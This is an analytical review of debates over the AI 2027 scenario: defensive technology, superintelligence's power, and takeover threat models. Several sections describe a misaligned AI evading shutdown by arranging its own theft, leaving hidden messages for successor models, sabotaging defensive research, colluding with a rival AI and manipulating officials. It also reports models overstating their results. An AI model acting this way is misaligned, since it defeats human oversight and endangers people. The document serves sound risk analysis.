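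The risk of a shutdown is much higher in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), an alternative scenario with three American companies only a month apart. Agent-4 foresees that OpenBrain may turn it off. It treats copying itself out as a last resort because it would then have little computing power and no powerful allies, which are much the same reasons Lifland gives. Instead it lets Chinese hackers steal it, which gives it a large datacentre, an innocent explanation for its escape and an ally in DeepCent's AI. After the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down, it publishes itself online and invites dozens of governments to run it, telling them that America will otherwise dominate them. In this story, even an AI that leaves its company does best by finding another host that will give it computing power and listen to its advice.

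Some critics think Agent-4 is far too passive in the original scenario. It runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and thinks far faster than any person, so it could presumably earn money, bribe or blackmail executives, arrange a change of leadership or leave hidden messages for later models. Instead, it mostly interferes with research. Defenders reply that this interference is how it takes over, because Agent-5 can do the rest once it has the goals Agent-4 wants. Agent-4 might also be brilliant at AI research but mediocre at office politics. And every bribe or threat would risk discovery while people could still switch it off. That risk is a good reason to avoid bribery, but a weaker reason to avoid hidden messages, which would take little effort and be hard to find.

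The disagreement affects how much people could achieve by voting the other way. An alarmed committee can still shut down a misaligned AI that has stayed in place and made no preparations, but the 6–4 vote comes too late if the AI has copies elsewhere.

### What the authors have qualified

The authors' median forecasts were already later than 2027, their most likely year, and have since moved later still. A median forecast means the forecaster thinks the event has an even chance of happening by that date. In forecasts like these, it usually falls after the most likely year, because AI could easily arrive decades late but can't arrive before the present. In an interview recorded before *AI 2040* came out, Lifland said that Kokotajlo's median for AI better than top human experts at practically all cognitive tasks was 2028 at publication and had since moved to about 2030. Lifland's own median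 was 2035, which he said might soon become 2034, with superintelligence around 2036. Both men thought the most likely year was earlier, in 2028 or 2029. Lifland warned that impressive new models might already have shortened these estimates.

He also now thinks that several companies will probably be close together. AI 2027 gave OpenBrain a clear lead because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the writing began in early 2024. By the time the writers realised that other companies were catching up, changing this would have meant rewriting the whole plot. A close race would make it harder for a company to keep its best models secret for months. It would also create more centres of power that could check one another, though the companies might trust each other so little that they cut more corners. Filan suggested that an AI in one of three equal companies might influence only a third of the government.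 Lifland thought that the government might well pick a favourite, whose AI would then have most of the influence even if its rivals were nearly as capable. He was unsure about this, and the race ending depends on it more than on the date.

Human extinction is also less certain than the story suggests. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50 percent, and said that many of the story's authors were close to 50 percent when they wrote it. He thinks that keeping people alive would slow the AI's industrial expansion only slightly, so an AI that cared about them even a little might do it. People who survived this way would still be under the AI's control.

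The MIRI researcher thought the race ending was the more realistic of the two and agreed that people would have lost once Agent-5 could influence its supervisors. The researcher also thought the scenario was too smooth, because a writer who always picks the most plausible next step leaves out the wars, scandals and new laws that disrupt real plans. Such surprises can delay AI more than they can speed it up. Lifland acknowledged the problem. He gave the example of something with a 3 percent chance of happening each month, which a story built from the most likely events would always leave out. Over two years, it would have about an even chance of happening at least once (1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.52). He thought the scenario probably should have included more such events, but any particular one would have been improbable and easy for critics to attack.

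The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies, governments and AIs, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The MIRI researcher encouraged Kokotajlo to compile figures on how the exercises had ended. Those figures would show how often players with different instincts arrive at the same result, but they would still be evidence about what players expect, and no player has faced a real superintelligence.

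### The steps the argument needs

The AI Futures Project says it isn't attached to this particular version of events. The margin of the vote and the year could change, and the special economic zones could be dropped, without affecting the argument. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, calls the zones a natural solution for a country that has both superintelligences and an ordinary economy, while the MIRI researcher suspects that a superintelligence would just persuade people to let it build wherever it wanted. The researcher also doubts that it would need a biological weapon, since it could gradually replace people with more efficient tools and decide what to do with the people afterwards.

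Robots matter more, but only for the second half of the story, because without them the AI would still need human workers and couldn't safely get rid of them. It could decide what those workers did, though, just as a government can without robots. The deal between the AIs matters only if OpenBrain's Agent-5 has a rival superintelligence. If DeepCent's AI had been loyal to China's leaders, or had wanted something that Agent-5 couldn't offer, the rivalry might have exposed them both.

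The argument depends on the events of late 2027. An AI with lasting goals of its own has to keep running after the first warnings, either because people overrule them or because it has protected itself against a shutdown. It has to pass those goals on to the models that replace it. The people in charge have to depend on its advice, with no way to check whether it is honest and no independent adviser of similar ability who could tell them. They also have to keep preferring its help to the safety of doing without it, even when a rival offers to stop. If any of these conditions failed, companies and governments could use superintelligence everywhere and still be able to withdraw it.

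## The case that defenders would keep pace

In *AI 2027*, the leading AI learns to cover prairies with factories and build new kinds of weapons, while the people it eventually kills have little more protection than they had in 2025. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, identifies this as the scenario's weak point in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but he accepts the scenario's fast progress and objects that only one side benefits from it. The scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, so technology that protects people should be improving quickly too. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

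Buterin disputes the premise of No counterweight. He accepts that the leading AI might be misaligned and in use everywhere, but he thinks its opponents could be strong enough to stop it. That depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources needed to attack successfully compared with those needed to prevent the attack. He considers this balance for disease, computer security and persuasion.

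### Disease

The attack in the race ending uses a dozen biological weapons released in major cities. They infect almost everyone without being noticed, and then a chemical spray makes them lethal. Drones kill the few survivors. The plan works only if the infection reaches nearly the whole population before anyone raises the alarm.

Buterin would prevent this with defences that people are already developing. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps would clean indoor air. Automatic tests would warn people within hours of infection, and sensors would look for viral sequences that nobody had seen before. PCR, the Covid test, can't do this because it copies only sequences its designers already know. Better vaccines and other treatments would strengthen immunity. He estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission 4-fold, immediate warnings 3-fold and even a crude boost to immunity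 in the airways 1.5-fold. Together these would make an 18-fold cut (4 × 3 × 1.5), and he gives a rough range of 10 to 20. He concludes that no existing airborne disease, even measles, could then spread.

Epidemiologists measure contagiousness by the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people a typical case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. For measles, researchers often cite an R0 of 12 to 18, according to the systematic review *The basic reproduction number (R0) of measles* (2017). Buterin's measures would reduce R0.

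| Cut in transmission | Measles with an R0 of 12 | Measles with an R0 of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 18-fold | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 20-fold | 0.6 | 0.9 |

His claim about measles therefore just about holds for an 18-fold cut, but at the low end of his range measles would still spread.

The usual R0 figure for measles is itself uncertain. Fu, Sbarra and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings*, fitted a transmission model to 172 surveys of measles antibodies from 57 countries. Only 12.8 percent of their estimates fell within the usual range of 12 to 18, while 75 percent were lower and 12.2 percent were higher. This mostly supports Buterin's argument, since an 18-fold cut would bring R0 down to 1 or less for about 88 percent of the estimates, though measles would keep spreading under the rest.

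Adoption is a bigger problem, because filters do nothing in rooms that don't have them. If half of all transmission happened in such rooms, a 4-fold cut in the other half would reduce the total only 1.6-fold (1/(0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6), and all three measures together would reduce it about 7-fold. Each case of measles would then infect between 1.7 and 2.5 people. An AI could also design a pathogen more contagious than measles, or release one in so many places that it hardly needed to spread from person to person.

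Buterin admits that these defences would not cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, which immune systems might not recognise). He doubts that an attack with either could succeed as suddenly and completely as the one in the scenario, and he thinks it is easier to see how people could defend themselves with similar technology. He expects a full biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous whatever people do.

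People who build AI also worry about the period before such defences are ready. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that almost all the AI leaders it asked about their biggest fear named a pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly to stop. They feared that someone might make one with AI's help before detection and prevention are good enough, which Axios considered plausible but not likely.

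### Computer security

Sensors and air filters would be little use if the AI could switch them off remotely. Buterin thinks defenders will eventually have the advantage in software security because developers can search their code for flaws before releasing it, though he acknowledges that many security professionals think the best anyone can do is patch flaws quickly as they are found. If only attackers had a superintelligent bug-finder, they would find many flaws at first. Once everyone had such tools, developers would run them on each new version, leaving attackers little to exploit. Developers could also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. The security expert Bruce Schneier also expects AI to favour defenders eventually, but in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) he predicts a more dangerous period first, partly because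 the owners of many systems can't or won't patch them.

Buterin supports his view with a trend in the number of bugs per thousand lines of carefully secured code. The figures come from a survey by an AI research tool, which is thin evidence for a forecast about superintelligence. His better argument starts from the scenario itself. *AI 2027* describes 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If together they couldn't write code without fatal flaws, he says, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes. This is a good reason to think secure code would be possible there. But these are all copies of the AI that people need protection from, so people wouldn't necessarily get the code.

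He expected some flaws to survive because it is hard to specify exactly what people want a program to do. In 2025 he thought this would not affect what matters most, whether an attacker can take control of the systems keeping people alive. He seems to have become more cautious since. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* reports that in September 2026 he still thought security naturally favoured defenders, and expected AI to prove even very complicated programs secure. But he warned that a definition of "secure" can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something important. A proof covers only what the definition includes, so a superintelligent attacker would presumably look for what it left out.

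### Persuasion

An AI could also defeat these defences by convincing people that they don't need them, or that anyone who builds them is a criminal. To protect against this, Buterin suggests that people get their information from many separate sources, so that nobody can control all of it, and have AI on their own devices that serves their interests. A Taiwanese app already checks messages on the user's phone for scams and rumours. With a much better version, people facing a superintelligent persuader would have help from an AI only slightly less intelligent than it.

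He concedes that getting such tools to everyone in a few years would be very hard. But equipping the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions might be enough, and he says many of those he meets already consult several AIs.

Such an analyser would give the officials in *AI 2027* the independent check on Agent-5 that they lack. Because much of Agent-5's advice is good, the analyser would have to identify what the advice left out and whose interests it served, as well as detect manipulation.

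Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, doubts that anyone could supply such a tool. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), he points out that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. No other American company has an AI that is both trustworthy and nearly as capable as OpenBrain's. The Chinese company DeepCent might have one that is capable enough, but it is also misaligned, and American officials wouldn't trust it anyway. Academics or small companies might learn to align an AI of human ability in 2028, but that would be too late, and Agent-5 might be working to hinder them.

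His co-author Eli Lifland put more weight on whether people could learn to test an AI's alignment. The AIs in the story would have to keep people from discovering a reliable test, perhaps for a long time. Lifland thought a superintelligence could probably do this, but an AI only somewhat better than humans might struggle.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI doubts that people would build the defences in time. He was responding to the general claim that defensive AI will stay ahead, and had not yet read Buterin's essay. He asked where the AI was that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it before it was needed. He added that even after Covid, governments had not shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in defences. His examples show that people often neglect defences they could have had. Superintelligence might make defences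 much cheaper, but somebody would still have to decide to build them before an attack.

### What the defences depend on

Buterin names three conditions for his defences to protect more than a small community of enthusiasts:

1. Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI doesn't control all of them.
2. The leading AI can't hack everyone's defences and disable them at once.
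3. It doesn't control the world's information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Buterin thinks governments might all come to depend on one contractor, such as Palantir, or might choose local and open-source technology instead. In *AI 2027*, governments make the wrong choice well before the attack. By 2030 Consensus-1, the joint American and Chinese AI, has captured both government and the media. For Buterin's defences to work, the story would have to change years before 2030, while people could still choose who ran their security.

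Kokotajlo accepts that meeting the conditions might prevent a sudden massacre but doesn't think it would prevent defeat. France could have a power grid that no superintelligence could hack and still face an army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who joined the discussion, took the first condition to imply that no single AI would control even the American armed forces. He thought the government might well buy military AI from several companies, so different units could run on different systems. This wouldn't help if the systems all turned out to be misaligned and joined forces.

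Buterin also hopes that people might not need to be sure of surviving an attack, because a high chance that it would partly fail could deter an AI that already had a powerful position. If a failed attack would leave the AI with nothing, it should attack only if its chance of success is greater than the share of its aims it could achieve without attacking. An AI that expected to achieve 95 percent of its aims without attacking would therefore refuse a 90 percent chance of victory.

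An AI that expected to be shut down would have much less to lose. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario about competing companies, two misaligned AIs know that an American rival will soon overtake them. They push countries towards war even though they put their chance of taking over at only 10 percent. Buterin's deterrent would therefore work best on an AI that was already getting most of what it wanted. In that case people would survive, but the AI's goals might still decide most of what happened.

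Kokotajlo agrees that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, which he and his co-authors had to keep short and simple. He still thinks people's prospects would be grim once a company and a government trusted a deceptive superintelligence, because it would be more skilled than its human opponents and also in a stronger position.

### Who would build them

The alignment researcher Abram Demski read Buterin as accepting everything in the scenario except its last step, the killing. He made the familiar objection that a superintelligence would have a better plan than any that people can think of and rebut. His other objection, which is harder to answer, was that the defensive technology in this world would come from AIs, and the best AIs are all allied with one another. If a particular defence threatened their plans, they could choose not to invent it or make a poor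 version. Another reader imagined them selling filters that stopped every virus except the one they meant to use.

Kokotajlo makes the same argument. He imagines the leading companies absorbing or crushing their competitors in 2028, so that almost every new technology comes from misaligned AIs. AI companies already hope to supply defences. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that defence would require powerful, aligned AI and would be a primary focus of the company's model deployment. If that AI were misaligned, customers would be relying for protection on the system that threatened them.

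Tom Davidson, who studies rapid AI progress at the research group Forethought, thought people might notice if the AIs held back. OpenBrain's staff could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence of misalignment. The staff could then train the AI not to hold back, and that training might remove the goals it was trying to protect by concealing what it knew.

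Kokotajlo replied by comparing the AIs to OpenAI, which could spend much more on new forms of corporate governance to keep power from concentrating in its own hands. It doesn't, but hardly anyone treats this as proof of bad intentions, because people disagree about what the company ought to do. Similarly, the AIs could make a show of funding many defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop them. Some employees would become suspicious but be unable to convince the rest.

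Finnveden thought the comparison understated the employees' power. If everyone at OpenBrain insisted on defensive work, the AIs would be more like a company under pressure from the whole US government and most of civil society than one facing a few nonprofits. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and only a few worried junior staff. Davidson thought OpenBrain was unlikely to make so much effort, and he was unsure how much it would help. They mainly disagreed about how suspicious the people in charge would be. Davidson's test works only if human experts can still recognise a good idea when the AI hasn't suggested it, which would become less likely as the AI improved.

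A trustworthy rival AI would be a better source of defences, provided it wasn't too far behind. Kokotajlo thinks six months is probably too far, because the stronger AI could find a strategy its rival had missed or sabotage the rival's countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even during an intelligence explosion. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects the work of alignment to set a company back more than three months.

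Davidson answered that a six-month lag seems fine when both an AI takeover and the construction of physical infrastructure take years. The scenario's dates partly support him. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030, so a developer six months behind would have about two years to install filters and sensors. The lead matters much more for hacking and planning, which don't have to wait for factories. According to the AI Futures Project, the copies of Agent-5 experience a century of thought in the first half of 2028. A rival six months behind might therefore equip every building in time and still lose control of the equipment.

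Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story up to 2035, explaining who builds the analysers and when. He predicted that Buterin would find it hard to get them built before Agent-5 could interfere.

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario gives a partial answer. One of OpenBrain's competitors, only a month behind, has an aligned AI called Elara-3. It helps to expose Agent-4, gains most of OpenBrain's computing power and eventually overtakes Agent-4. Elara-3 benefits from having people on its side and from being honest, because a false story has holes that a true one doesn't. Agent-4, however, can break laws and attack wherever attacking is easier than defending. The scenario's author thinks the misaligned AIs would have won if they had had more time before Elara-3 pulled ahead. He also says he made Elara-3 aligned partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than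 his colleagues. In his version, the defenders keep up because OpenBrain's lead is short and a competitor has solved the alignment problem that OpenBrain couldn't.

### One leading project or several

Buterin concludes that a single dominant AI project is dangerous even if its builders mean well, because nobody could resist if its AI turned out to be misaligned. He thinks that racing to beat China and treating all open-source AI as a threat both make such a project more likely. He would rather "armor the sheep", or strengthen everyone's defenses, than have one power hunt down every attacker, since a misaligned AI could take over that power's surveillance and weapons. He still wants superintelligence to arrive later, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware with no military exemption. He doesn't think making a model open-source is enough to justify speeding up frontier AI.

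Buterin also doesn't want every ability to spread at once. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reports that in October 2026 he supported the decision by the Chinese company Moonshot AI to leave advanced hacking skills out of its open model Kimi 3.1. He said the world needed as much time as possible to check old code and verify new code. He considered it much less harmful to restrict what people can do with a model than to restrict who can use it.

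Davidson drew the same conclusion about concentration. If a trustworthy AI can protect people despite being some months behind, then it is good news if even one company solves alignment, and governments have a reason not to merge the companies into one project. Demski doubted that more companies would be enough, because even hundreds of them would train their AIs with similar methods and data, and the AIs might all go wrong in similar ways.

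Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that building one dominant AI and hoping it is aligned is not the only path, and that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if defence can work. But he thinks shielding potential targets is sometimes impractical. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, for example, because they can't protect everyone from every attack. He could accept some misaligned AIs as long as the most powerful ones were aligned. He wants countries to jointly govern the development of advanced AI, in an arrangement he compares to the UN Security Council, and he thinks this could work even if attackers generally have the advantage.

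## The case that ability is not power

Buterin and Kokotajlo argue about who could resist a superintelligence, but both assume it would be formidable. Other critics question that assumption, because getting one's way also takes money, legal authority, physical access and other people's cooperation, and an AI system doesn't acquire these just by becoming cleverer. This is an objection to the premise of Advantage, and it would apply even if no rival AI existed.

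The best-known version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs, and that its effects depend on what people and institutions do with it. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

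### From capability to power

Kapoor and Narayanan define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Humans have gained an enormous amount of it since prehistory through knowledge, tools and technology, with almost no change in their brains. In a sense, people today are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors. Kapoor and Narayanan regard AI as another of these tools, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people working with its help.

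They therefore consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. In that conception, species fall on a single scale of intelligence, with a future AI far above humans. An essay in the magazine Persuasion goes further and treats intelligence as a subjective judgement, like beauty. But a system could be much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task even if no single scale could measure its intelligence.

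The comparison with AI-assisted people is a better objection, but it assumes the AI is really helping them. In *AI 2027*, the officials who consult Agent-5 have the most capable assistant in the world, and they lose control because of it. People don't necessarily gain power by working with an AI that has its own goals.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI will keep getting more capable indefinitely. The worry is that more capable systems will gain more power and people will then lose control of them. Those who expect superintelligence mostly think a sufficiently capable system will become powerful whatever people do, so they try to give it good goals. Kapoor and Narayanan put little faith in alignment and would rather keep capable systems from becoming powerful.

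They take many of their methods from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a safety threshold, and designers can make its actions reversible. Auditors examine it before release, monitors watch it afterwards, and simpler, more reliable AI systems can supervise more capable ones. They argue against having a person approve every action, because that person would start approving actions without checking them, or the company would lose out to a less careful rival. They expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work.

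These methods suit a system that malfunctions, but it is less clear that they would hold one that was looking for ways around them. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses older models to monitor more capable ones, and the older ones can't keep up. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan reply that many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better design doesn't entitle a system to sign contracts or command troops, though it may make people more willing to let it do so.

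They also predict that few real tasks allow AI to outperform people by as much as it does in chess. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit that chance imposes on both tasks. Scott Alexander objected that there is no reason evolution would have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. They answered that biology doesn't fix human ability, since better polls, training and AI tools all improve human forecasters. They argued that forecasting needs relatively little computation, so a much faster machine gains little from its speed.

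On persuasion, they pointed out that tests often involve only small requests. In one study, researchers measured whether an AI could get people to believe a claim or donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. Such results are weak evidence of whether it could talk someone into doing something dangerous. Even if their prediction is right, the path in *AI 2027* remains possible, because Agent-5 mostly offers people things they already want.

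### How fast institutions change

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because a new capability has to pass through several stages first. Narayanan illustrates these stages with programming in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank. Researchers invent large language models, and companies build code editors around them. Some people then start making simple apps for themselves. People and organisations change how they work only in the last stage, perhaps until everyone has software made just for them. Each stage has its own speed limits, and better models mostly speed up the early stages.

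The two therefore distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can release a model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but they may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

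Those figures are old, and some organisations have moved much faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, at list prices, in October 2026, 62 percent more than in September. An AI company is presumably the easiest place to adopt AI, but it is also where the loss of control in *AI 2027* begins. That scenario needs early adoption only by one company and the top of one government, so it could happen while most hospitals and law firms were still working much as they do now.

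*AI is not normal technology* makes a related objection: even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, they may not stay continuous with those of past technologies. Slow adoption also offers no protection against an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026 that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. Against attacks, they rely on resilience, meaning defences spread throughout society. A misaligned AI that broke into computer systems would be an attacker in this sense, so the argument from slow diffusion applies to systems that need people's permission but hardly at all to those that don't.

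### What changed by November 2026

In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. They thought the field was nowhere near it, and that it wouldn't lead to superintelligence anyway because the obstacles outside the system would remain. In a footnote to their guide, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

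By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were treating recursive self-improvement as a research priority. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they announced a nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and the first question on its agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects.

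Kapoor and colleagues explain their position with a four-quadrant chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics take only the potential seriously, since both groups expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Others take the bottlenecks seriously and want to preserve existing institutions. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves among the few who take both seriously.

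They are also more critical of institutions than the 2025 essay was. If clinical trials are what delays new drugs, they want to know how to make trials faster, perhaps by doing some of the testing in simulation. This is in tension with their earlier argument, because some of the slow procedures that limit AI's benefits also limit the harm it can do. Anyone who wants to speed up the benefits has to work out which delays are also safeguards.

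### Proofs and open-ended work

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Settling it was about as hard as verifiable tasks get. Anyone who can follow a proof can check each step, and a computer can check it if it is written in a suitable formal language.

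A month earlier, the research group Epoch AI had reported a very different result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* The group asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already had information about the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

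Epoch could measure each method's gain, so the contrast isn't simply between tasks with clear answers and tasks without them. But a model trying to invent a training method has to pay for an experiment to test each idea, and has to decide which ideas are worth the money, whereas someone proving a theorem can find out that a step is wrong at almost no cost.

Judgement was also the problem when Kapoor, Narayanan and their collaborators tested agents on research with no such number. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes how they gave agents six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose original authors then reviewed the results. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents could read the literature and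 run hundreds of experiments without help, but they dropped promising ideas after trying them on poor data and stuck with weak ones. Their own automated reviews found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, though neither spent half its budget.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The gap may also be closing. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13 percent in March 2026 to 35 percent in October. The rate varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

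Taking control of a country would be open-ended work of the hardest kind, and nobody can rehearse it thousands of times against an automatic checker. If AI remains worse at open-ended work than at work that can be checked automatically, it could surpass every mathematician and still be a mediocre strategist. But such a system wouldn't be a superintelligence, so the gap is evidence about how soon superintelligence might arrive and only weak evidence about what it could do. Some dangerous skills also aren't open-ended, such as hacking, where the attacker knows immediately whether a break-in has worked.

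### How much one clever mind can do

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether individual intelligence explains human power at all. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from what millions of other people discovered, and from banks, shops and communications that let strangers work together.

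She concludes that we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to invent technology somewhat better than humanity's. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. An AI moderately better than von Neumann might make a large difference to one project, but it wouldn't outdo a whole society.

This argument is strong against a single system but much weaker against the numbers of systems that Karnofsky and *AI 2027* describe. In *AI 2027*, there are 300,000 copies of Agent-4, three times the number of people in Grace's example, and they think at least 50 times faster. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing stored knowledge and at coordinating, which would make them at least as likely to outperform humans as the usual argument implies.

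Her point about social position is harder to answer. Bob's power also depends on whether he has a job, a vote and people who listen to him. AI systems mostly have no property or legal rights, and their owners collect what they earn. People also can't be sure of an AI's goals, which gives them a reason to prefer a human with good software who is nearly as capable as the AI. Grace adds that differences in ability among people don't seem to bring much control. She cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence.

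These figures are weak evidence about superintelligence, because people who differ in IQ still think at similar speeds and none of them can make a thousand copies of themselves. But the figures do show that talent needs an institution behind it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026). He notes that if intelligence were the ability to achieve one's goals, Donald Trump would be the most intelligent person in the world. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, though his country, which had many people like him, built an empire.

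Patel expects automated companies to beat everyone else through ordinary market competition, without any single AI outwitting the world. One of his readers was not reassured, because an AI that can copy itself and share its memories is already a collective. If such companies came to own most of the economy, AI systems could make most of its decisions without having to win a conflict.

### What nobody can predict

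Planning requires some idea of what will happen, and there may be limits on prediction that no amount of intelligence can overcome. *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, from the research project AI Impacts, imagines a mind with as much computing power and memory as the laws of physics allow. Even this mind would struggle to predict chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start grow exponentially.

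Suppose that a forecaster's errors double every two days. An initial error e₀ grows to e₀ × 2^(t/2) after t days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches some size E. This happens after

t = 2 × log₂(E/e₀) days.

Measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely divides e₀ by 10, which adds about 6.6 days to the forecast (2 × log₂(10)). Measuring them a million times more precisely adds only about 40 days. To see a year further ahead, the measurements would have to be about 10⁵⁵ times more precise. Better thinking can help a forecaster use the measurements well, but it can't supply precision that the instruments don't have.

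If politics and war are at all like this, a superintelligence couldn't plan a takeover years in advance and expect every step to work. A commenter on the AI Impacts post said more generally that an agent can't control what it can't predict. Another replied that machines could still influence a great many outcomes more subtly than people can.

The reply is right about most practical contests, because a system doesn't have to foresee everything if it foresees more than its opponents. If its opponents can see ten days ahead and it can see 16.6, it may be able to buy what they are about to need or move before they know they are in danger. Grace, too, expects AI to have plenty of room for improvement in competitive tasks, where success depends on being better than the opponent. Chaos also limits both sides, and in war it might hurt the defenders more.

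A system can also correct its course as events unfold. In the example above, if it measures the situation and adjusts every two days, its errors only double before it can correct them, so it never needs a forecast longer than two days. Pilots keep aircraft on course in the same way through turbulence that nobody could have predicted. But the system has to be able to observe events and act on them repeatedly, which again raises the question of who gives it access.

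People may give it that access. Participants in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, considered a future in which chief executives leave many decisions to AI, including high-level strategy. One pointed out that this wouldn't take anything like human-level general intelligence, because executives could rely on many separate systems with narrow skills. In that case no single system would have the company's power. But if the executives all relied on the same system, it would have the money, authority and cooperation that Grace and Patel say intelligence can't provide by itself. The objection that ability is not power is therefore weaker against an AI that people have put in charge than against one that has to seize control.

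### Why the two sides still disagree

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and had them discuss their reasons over about two months, but neither side moved much towards the other. The concerned participants gave a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records, gave 0.12 percent.

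The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, such as causing extinction or a major fall in population, and the concerned gave 40 percent. This question covered more kinds of harm, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, many of the sceptics evidently thought that AI could become very dangerous but doubted that it would happen this century.

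Koçak and colleagues point out that in this exchange, as in the podcast interviews they studied, the dispute was more about forecasts and causes than about morals. Optimists and pessimists on the same topic relied on a similar mix of facts, forecasts, definitions and values. Yet their conclusions about existential risk contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs the researchers compared, against 37 percent for jobs and 26 percent for human relationships.

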